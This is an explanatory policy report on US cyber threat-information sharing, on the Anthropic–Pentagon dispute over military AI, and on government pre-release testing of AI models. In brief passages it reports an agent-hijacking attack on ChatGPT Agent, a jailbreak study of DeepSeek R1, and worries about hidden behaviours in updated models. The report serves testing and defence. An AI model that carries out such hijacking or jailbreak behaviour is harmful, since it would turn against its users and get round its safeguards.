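The Act lets agencies use the information for cybersecurity, to prevent deaths or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage, so the law firm's statement that it limits them to cybersecurity is a little too simple. Congress asked inspectors general to report how often such prosecutions happen. Regulators may not use the information to punish the company for lawful activity, though they may draw on it when writing general rules. In the trust game above, these limits reduce both the developer's loss from a betrayal and the agency's gain.

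To get the full protection against lawsuits, a company generally has to send its information to the government through the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate another agency to receive it, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. Congress wrote these rules two years after the Snowden disclosures, when few companies wanted to be seen handing data to the NSA.

### A law that keeps expiring

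The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, hours before a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on 12 November, until 30 January 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that it lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February that ran to 30 September. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that this extension changed only the Act's end date. A stopgap spending law then moved that date to 11 December 2026.

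In early November it was unclear whether the Act would survive that deadline. The House had put a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had none. Thirty-five business groups wrote to congressional leaders in support of the ten-year renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wanted any long renewal to include limits on CISA, an agency whose past work against disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration's cyber officials had asked for a simple extension. The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill, after a vote to do so failed in July for unrelated reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

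The first lapse was a natural test of how much the protections matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect a renewal, so a permanent lapse could be worse. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws, depends on the Act.

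### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Act required the Department of Homeland Security to build a system for receiving companies' reports. The system, Automated Indicator Sharing, opened in 2016 and is free. Participants connect their computers to it and send indicators in a standard format. Software flags possible personal information for a human to check, and CISA removes the sender's name and sends the indicators to everyone on the relevant feed. The system has one feed for federal agencies, one for all participants and a small one for companies that have signed a closer agreement.

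Some indicators start out in classified reports. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), an audit by the DHS inspector general, describes how analysts removed the secret parts and entered the rest by hand into an unclassified system, because it had no automatic connection to the classified one. The background often stayed secret, so a company could receive a suspicious address without learning who used it or why it mattered, which is the usual drawback of a tear line.

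The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volumes are less informative than they look. The auditors could not confirm the totals for 2019 and 2020, because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and gave the auditors contradictory documents. Most of the 2022 collapse happened because one federal agency stopped supplying indicators, after previously providing about nine million. The Record says the agency had unspecified security concerns. The 2024 recovery came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the public feed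 and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the public feed would have carried about 550,000 items, hardly more than the year before. The total also counts an item once for each feed it appears on, so the number of distinct items in 2024 may have been closer to five million than ten million.

Only two of the 188 participants sent CISA any indicators in 2017, and nine of the 252 did in 2018. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts roughly this result when nobody enforces sharing, but CISA also made contributing difficult. The programme had no dedicated staff, and its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. Participants asked for training and reported file formats that did not work with their systems. Smaller companies could email a written report but had no one to convert it into the required format.

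Participants often received information that was of little use to them. The auditors questioned 17 participants about 2017 and 2018, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. Six had to look for more information elsewhere, although five called the programme effective or helpful. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found the same problem two years later, along with alerts about harmless addresses. A company that blocks such an address may cut off its own customers, and it will be slower to act on the next alert.

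CISA upgraded the system in March 2022, adding room for background information and a score for how well other sources support an indicator, but participation still fell. The auditors blame CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep participants. Participation probably also fell because everyone received the same feed. An earlier review by several inspectors general, summarised by Mondaq, criticised this. Companies told CISA that they could handle the volume but could not pick out the indicators relevant to their industry.

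For the 2025 audit, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all of them companies, and those the auditors interviewed found the system useful. Participants who found it useless had probably already left. The system costs about $1 million a month, or more than $110,000 a year per participant, though some participants are ISACs that pass the indicators on to many others.

CISA also stopped sharing classified indicators with companies because it decided that the results did not justify the technology and staff required. It shared more than 13,000 in 2020, about 2,300 in 2023 and none in 2024. In 2024 it also recorded 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector, the most in any year the auditors counted. Those people could still attend secret briefings, but their clearances were not enough to keep CISA sharing classified indicators.

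### Wider reviews

The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is more positive. It combines the findings of seven inspectors general and concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. The inspectors general knew of no harm to anyone's privacy or civil liberties, which had been the main fear when Congress passed the Act. Their review covers sharing by email, written reports and meetings as well as through the automated system, which may explain why their conclusion differs from the more critical one.

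The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, finds in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the Act "positively contributed" to sharing. GAO explains that companies previously had no readily available way to share this information. That claim seems too strong, since the banks' ISAC was 16 years old when the Act passed.

GAO had been more critical in 2023. It found 14 federal agencies using 11 different methods to share threat information, from ISACs to working groups, according to MSSP Alert. GAO recommended that CISA assess whether this mix of methods was the best one, and that the White House's cyber office measure what the sharing achieved. The cyber office agreed that such measures were missing but rejected its recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the CISA recommendation and promised to examine whether a full assessment was feasible.

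The government can say how many indicators it has distributed but not how many attacks they stopped, which is hard to count. It would be easier to record how long other companies take to block an attack after the first victim reports it.

### Working in the same room

Three newer arrangements rely more on conversation between analysts. One is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA started in August 2021 with about ten large technology, telecommunications and security companies. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. Engineers from the companies and CISA used a shared chat channel to compare what they were seeing, and CISA published a list of affected products. A review board later said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, although much of the credit must go to the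 thousands of other organisations that rushed to fix it.

The Collaborative then grew to hundreds of organisations. Some early members complained that it had become too big for frank discussion and that they got little in return. In 2024 CISA's own advisory committee recommended clearer rules on who could join and more focus on practical operations. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, which probably made these problems harder to fix.

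The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020, in an unclassified building outside the fence of its Maryland headquarters, so that people without clearances could visit. The center mainly serves companies that work for the Defense Department. They get free services, such as a filter that stops their computers from connecting to known malicious sites, and the NSA learns what its adversaries are trying against them. The center's analysts also exchange leads with large technology and security firms. The NSA may know from foreign intelligence which server a group of hackers is using, while an internet company can see which customers that server has contacted.

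This kind of exchange matters most against hackers who leave few indicators. In May 2023 Microsoft and several governments exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American infrastructure. The group used administrative tools already on its victims' computers and sent its traffic through home and office routers, so a list of malicious IP addresses would have been of limited use. Defenders had to compare patterns of behaviour and decide together which were suspicious.

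Since 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, has taken in staff from companies under a scheme called Industry 100. After security vetting, they work there part-time, often a day a week or less, while their employers keep paying them. A specialist from a telecommunications firm can warn government analysts before they publish advice that would not work on a real network. The specialist also learns more about the government's concerns, which helps the employer and may give it an advantage over firms that cannot spare anyone.

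The Centre is not a regulator, but Britain's data protection regulator can fine companies for losing customers' data. In 2019 the two promised that the Centre would not pass on what a victim told it without first asking for the victim's consent. In a 2023 agreement, the regulator also said it would consider lower fines for companies that cooperated with the Centre. The arrangement resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots.

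### Deciding whether to reveal a flaw

Companies also want to know whether the government tells them about the flaws it finds in their products. An intelligence agency can use an unknown flaw to break into a foreign target, but criminals and rival states may find the same flaw and use it against everyone else. The US government decides what to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules that the White House published in November 2017, it works roughly as follows:

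1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies involved. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw.
3. Those agencies discuss whether to disclose it. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence.
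4. If they cannot agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It includes the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Treasury.
5. If the decision is to disclose, someone normally tells the maker within seven working days. If the government keeps the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

Agencies can avoid the process when a contract or agreement with a partner forbids disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

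EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, shows what can happen when the government keeps a software flaw secret. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer remotely. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years. When the NSA learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion.

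In the NSA's defense, it warned Microsoft before the tool became public, and the victims had not installed the patch. But it gave that warning only after losing control of the tool, and every Windows user had unknowingly been at risk for five years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the military. Nobody outside government knows whether officials ever put this flaw through the review.

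The White House published the rules six months after WannaCry. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about another serious Windows flaw and, for the first time, let Microsoft credit it publicly. This was a credible signal because the NSA gave up a flaw it could have used for spying. Outsiders still cannot compare how many flaws the government discloses with how many it keeps, because it reported disclosing 39 in 2023, including ten it had earlier decided to keep, but did not say how many it was still keeping. The process is also set by White House policy, not by statute, so a president can change it without Congress.

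### What useful sharing had in common

Most participants left Automated Indicator Sharing even though it had the strongest legal protection of any of these channels. Protection from punishment removes a reason to keep quiet, but companies also need to get something in return for sharing. Wiley Rein says the Act strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telephone companies, and that the FBI praised the companies' cooperation. But those companies were already victims and badly needed help, so they had reason to cooperate even with weaker protection.

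The more useful exchanges mostly took place in small groups whose members both gave and received information, and whose analysts could ask each other what a warning meant. It is hard to tell which of these features mattered most, because they usually occurred together. The companies in these groups also had skilled security teams, which would have made them useful partners in almost any arrangement. Much of the favourable reporting on the closer partnerships comes from the agencies that run them. Automated Indicator Sharing looks bad partly because the law required auditors to examine it every two years, while the NSA's centre and Industry 100 have faced no comparable series of public audits.

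Small groups also leave out the organisations that most need help, such as a town's water utility. Banks have partly solved this with both a small centre for the largest firms and an ISAC that thousands can join. Frontier AI developers are few enough for their security staff to form a small group, but there are too many hospitals, utilities and small software firms that would have to act on their warnings to include them all.

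## How deep is the distrust over military use of AI?

Many more engineers object to helping the government kill people than to helping it stop hackers, which few oppose. Disputes over military work have led the Pentagon to lose two leading AI suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people to show analysts where to look. Google joined as a subcontractor that September, but many of its employees learned about the work only in early 2018. The company said its software was for "non-offensive uses only". Some employees objected that the military could use the same software to help choose targets.

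By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. The managers' secrecy had made matters worse. They told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but leaked emails discussed much larger sums. In one, a senior scientist urged colleagues to keep AI out of any publicity.

In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons, and on surveillance that violated international norms. The principles still allowed work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

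Maven continued with other companies. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, came to supply its main software, which for a time ran on Anthropic's Claude. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and agreed the following year to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The protest changed Google's policy for nearly seven years but did not stop Maven.

### What surveys found

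Three surveys from the years after Maven suggest that the protesters did not speak for everyone in the field. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (CSET, 2020), Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. Of these, 38% felt positive about working with the Defense Department, 39% neutral and 24% negative. Interesting problems were a large part of the attraction, and the most common worry was how the department would use the work. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than battlefield ones.

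In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences whether other researchers should work on particular military uses of AI. Some 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics, and strong opposition to surveillance work fell in between. The researchers put a good deal of trust in scientific and international organisations to manage AI in the public interest and little in national militaries. In contrast, about half of the 2,000 American adults whom Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed in 2018 had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI, roughly the same share as for university researchers.

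RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared software engineers at three Silicon Valley companies with engineers at defence contractors and graduates of top computer science departments. Respondents read descriptions of possible military uses of AI and rated how comfortable they were with each. Most accepted a wide range of uses, but about a third of the Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with those that involved lethal force. Nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States or its NATO allies. Fewer than 2% of the Silicon Valley engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20% of those at the contractors.

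These surveys predate ChatGPT, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond (only about 17% of those Zhang and colleagues invited responded). There seems to be no comparable survey of AI developers' staff from 2025 or 2026. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic, but people who volunteer for a court case are a poor guide to what their colleagues think.

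### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's policy resembled the pattern in the surveys, in that the company accepted most military work and refused a little. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Security agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

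The department used a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. Officials could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition, so it had to trust the department to comply.

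In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI service for its own staff. The department insisted on a new clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic gave a practical reason for its ban on autonomous weapons, saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work and that a mistake could be very grave. Its objection to surveillance had more to do with the law. Agencies can often buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant, for example, and an AI model could turn such records into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not written existing laws with this in mind. It also said that giving up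 the limits would betray the purpose for which its founders started the company.

The department replied that elected leaders and commanders are responsible for military decisions and that no supplier should have a veto over them. The department's own policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, although it did not ban autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier to approve an exception.

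### A supply chain risk

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. These threats conflicted, because they treated the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

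Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

Michael wrote the department's justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that a hostile supplier could disable or alter a model during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

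Other agencies had already begun to comply. The NNSA, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used them, and it sent the company stop-work orders. The dispute over a military contract had spread to an agency that Anthropic relied on for safety, but it is not clear whether this interrupted the nuclear testing.

Lin suspended the president's order, the contractor ban and one of the two designations on 26 March. Challenges to the other designation go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend that designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had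 been at war with Iran since the end of February.

### The rivals step in

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater". On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI tools on its classified networks, where Claude had until recently been the only model. The seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They agreed to "lawful operational use", according to Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*.

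That phrase does not show what limits, if any, each company kept. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) explains that *The Intercept* had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But the agreements clearly weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, and other companies now know how quickly the Pentagon can replace a company that refuses a particular use.

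By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude, including all the work on Maven, and expected to finish that month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. That is a good reason to use several suppliers even if the department trusts all of them. Michael added that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he had good reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours at work. He attributed the difference more to the restrictions on the government's systems than to the models.

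The department kept relying on Claude during the dispute. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), *CNBC* reported that the department used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed.

### The vendor clauses of NSPM-11

Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June that turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. It is known as NSPM-11, and its full title is The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 2 tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can do any of the following to an AI system that personnel depend on:

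- prevent its use
- disable or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

If this clause is about technical control, Anthropic probably complies already, because Lin found that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. If a ban in a contract also counts as preventing use, Anthropic's two limits break the rule. The clause refers to a company's "capability", which suggests technical control, but officials will probably read it more broadly given the dispute that preceded it.

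Under section 3, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies. The rule also covers work as a subcontractor. The head of an agency may waive it for up to a year where national security requires, including for sharing threat intelligence or testing models, but must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

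The waiver clause is a sensible precaution because it allows warnings to continue after a contract has broken down. But it is fragile, because an agency head who wants to keep such an arrangement with a company out of favour must defend it to the White House every year. In the repeated game described earlier, a greater chance that the arrangement will end gives each side less reason to behave well. However, the clause applies only to contracts, so a company can still warn an agency without a contract.

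The memorandum also covers the two uses that Anthropic refused. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban does not meet Anthropic's objection, which was to surveillance that the law allows. In both cases the government still sets the limits, and it can change its own policies without asking a supplier.

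### Two courts disagree

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about what had happened. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) sets out and criticises the appeals court's reasoning.

| Point in dispute | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
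|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic tamper with Claude? | It has no access after delivery, and Claude is no riskier than other models | It trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | It covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic does not qualify | The law in this case also covers a supplier who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, with or without malice |
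| Was the designation a punishment for speech? | Yes, the government wanted to make an example of a critic | No, it followed from the failure of the contract talks |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, nothing was urgent enough to skip it | No, a war was about to begin |

On the facts, Lin has the better argument about tampering. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could access an installed model, and a new version would have to pass the department's tests before anyone used it. But no test can rule out every hidden behaviour in a large AI model, so the appeals court's worry has some basis, though it would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

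The evidence is mixed on whether the department punished Anthropic for its public statements. Michael cited those statements in his memorandum as one reason for distrusting the company, and Hegseth dwelt on its "arrogance" in his announcement. But the department acted only after Anthropic had refused its terms, and Amodei had publicly warned about the dangers of AI for years without any such response. Most likely, the refusal started the conflict and the publicity made the penalty harsher.

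Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the president's side. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Michael told *CNBC* that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. In the meantime, military contractors may have to report any use of Claude in their government work, and stop using it there if the department tells them to.

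In early December 2026 the Pentagon was shutting out Anthropic, while other parts of the government, including the White House, were treating it as a partner. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector could now use Mythos 5.2, a model that finds flaws in software. Some of the organisations in an earlier trial said they had found at least 129,000 flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious these were or how many have been fixed. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that White House officials met Anthropic and five other companies on 3 December to discuss a voluntary agreement on AI safety.

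### A private veto or a punished refusal?

Supporters of the Pentagon see the dispute as a question of who governs. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a supplier of essential technology cannot also keep control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Amodei. The argument becomes stronger as the military comes to depend on a few models, since a private company's usage policy could then shape how a country fights.

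Anthropic's supporters answer that declining to sell something is not a veto. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, and did so within a few months. Amodei had offered to help with the move. Even Lin, who ruled against the government, agreed that the department may choose any supplier. The case against private vetoes therefore justifies ending the contract. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the military, since Anthropic's limits on its use would still apply. But it does not justify calling an American company a potential saboteur, or forbidding contractors to buy from it for purposes unrelated to defence.

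The extra penalties matter for communication between AI developers and national security agencies because other developers could see them. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI at major companies warned that the designation would discourage open debate about AI's dangers.

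Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges treated the unpredictability of AI models as a reason to side with the government. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that admitting a model's weaknesses to the government can help officials build a case for excluding the company.

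Developers have shown little sign of becoming less candid so far. In April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using the model soon afterwards. But Anthropic may be unusual, since it talks about the dangers of AI more than most companies do and also wanted to repair its relations with Washington. A loss of candor would also be hard to detect, because outsiders can't count the warnings a company decides not to give.

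### Does selling to the military build trust?

A contract can make it easier to set up a warning channel. It gives a company a reason to obtain clearances. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting would have been hard to justify without any government work. Officials who use a model every day also learn what it does well and badly, and people on both sides get to know one another. Amodei and Michael were still exchanging drafts by email after Hegseth had publicly called the company treacherous.

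But a customer and a supplier also have reasons to be careful with each other. A company that hopes to renew a contract may play down its model's faults, which the agency most needs to know about. The customer can threaten to stop buying, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Secret military work can also damage trust inside the company, as Google found. An engineer may be slower to report a model's weaknesses if they suspect the report will help a weapons programme.

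The Anthropic case suggests that a developer's sales to the government and its warnings to the government depend on each other less than one might expect. Two years of praised service did not protect the company once it and the government disagreed about principles. Its warning about Mythos then reached the government while their commercial relationship was at its worst. Mythos was exceptional, though, because officials could hardly ignore a model so good at finding flaws in software. A smaller developer with a less dramatic warning and no contract might struggle to find anyone to listen.

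It would be safer if different officials received a developer's warnings and negotiated its contracts, and if the agreement to share warnings explicitly survived the end of those contracts. The British agreement on cyberattacks similarly keeps companies' reports away from the data protection regulator. Separation would have limits in the United States, because a president can order every agency to drop a company at once, as Trump did on 27 February. A law protecting these agreements would be harder to undo than the yearly waivers in NSPM-11.

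## How do security agencies test AI models before release?

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude in 2026, other parts of the US government kept testing Anthropic's newest models. Two civilian institutes, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, do much of the government testing of AI models and bring in experts from the security agencies when needed. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

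### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

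NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model, often before release. It frequently supplies a version with weaker safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows.
2. CAISI's staff measure abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, whose founding members included the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities.
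3. CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change.
4. Officials learn what the newest models can do and how American models compare with foreign ones.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models still unreleased. The public has seen the results of only a few.

A test that OpenAI described in September 2025 shows how developers can benefit. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. The early access helped CAISI's engineers understand the system, and after its launch that July they found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker could combine these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, then take over the computer systems it was using and pose as the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within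 one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing how quickly it responded, but few companies would invent a flaw this serious.

CAISI has been freer to publish its findings on Chinese models, because anyone can download many of them and CAISI doesn't need the developers' agreement. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Outsiders can repeat the test, which is important because CAISI also promotes American AI and might welcome such a result.

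In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* account that names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the order. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reports with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the end of the month. It makes sense to keep an attack method secret while it still works, but if CAISI publishes nothing, developers can quote its praise and leave out its criticism without outsiders knowing.

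### Testing for nuclear secrets

The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows how a company can benefit from classified information it cannot access. The partnership began in April 2024. Six months later, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). As part of the partnership, NNSA staff questioned Claude in a secure facility for a year to see whether it would reveal dangerous information.

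The two sides then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. According to Anthropic, the NNSA used what it had learned to list signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a security classification that let it share the list with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

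They also had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not share secret weapons information for a test, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore used some example questions from the NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

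The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, so perhaps 80 were harmless. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

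Small error rates matter because real customers very rarely ask how to build a bomb. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is dangerous. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would raise about 200 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. When Anthropic put the classifier into use, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as being about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were asking dangerous questions without knowing it was there. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic has not given error rates for real conversations.

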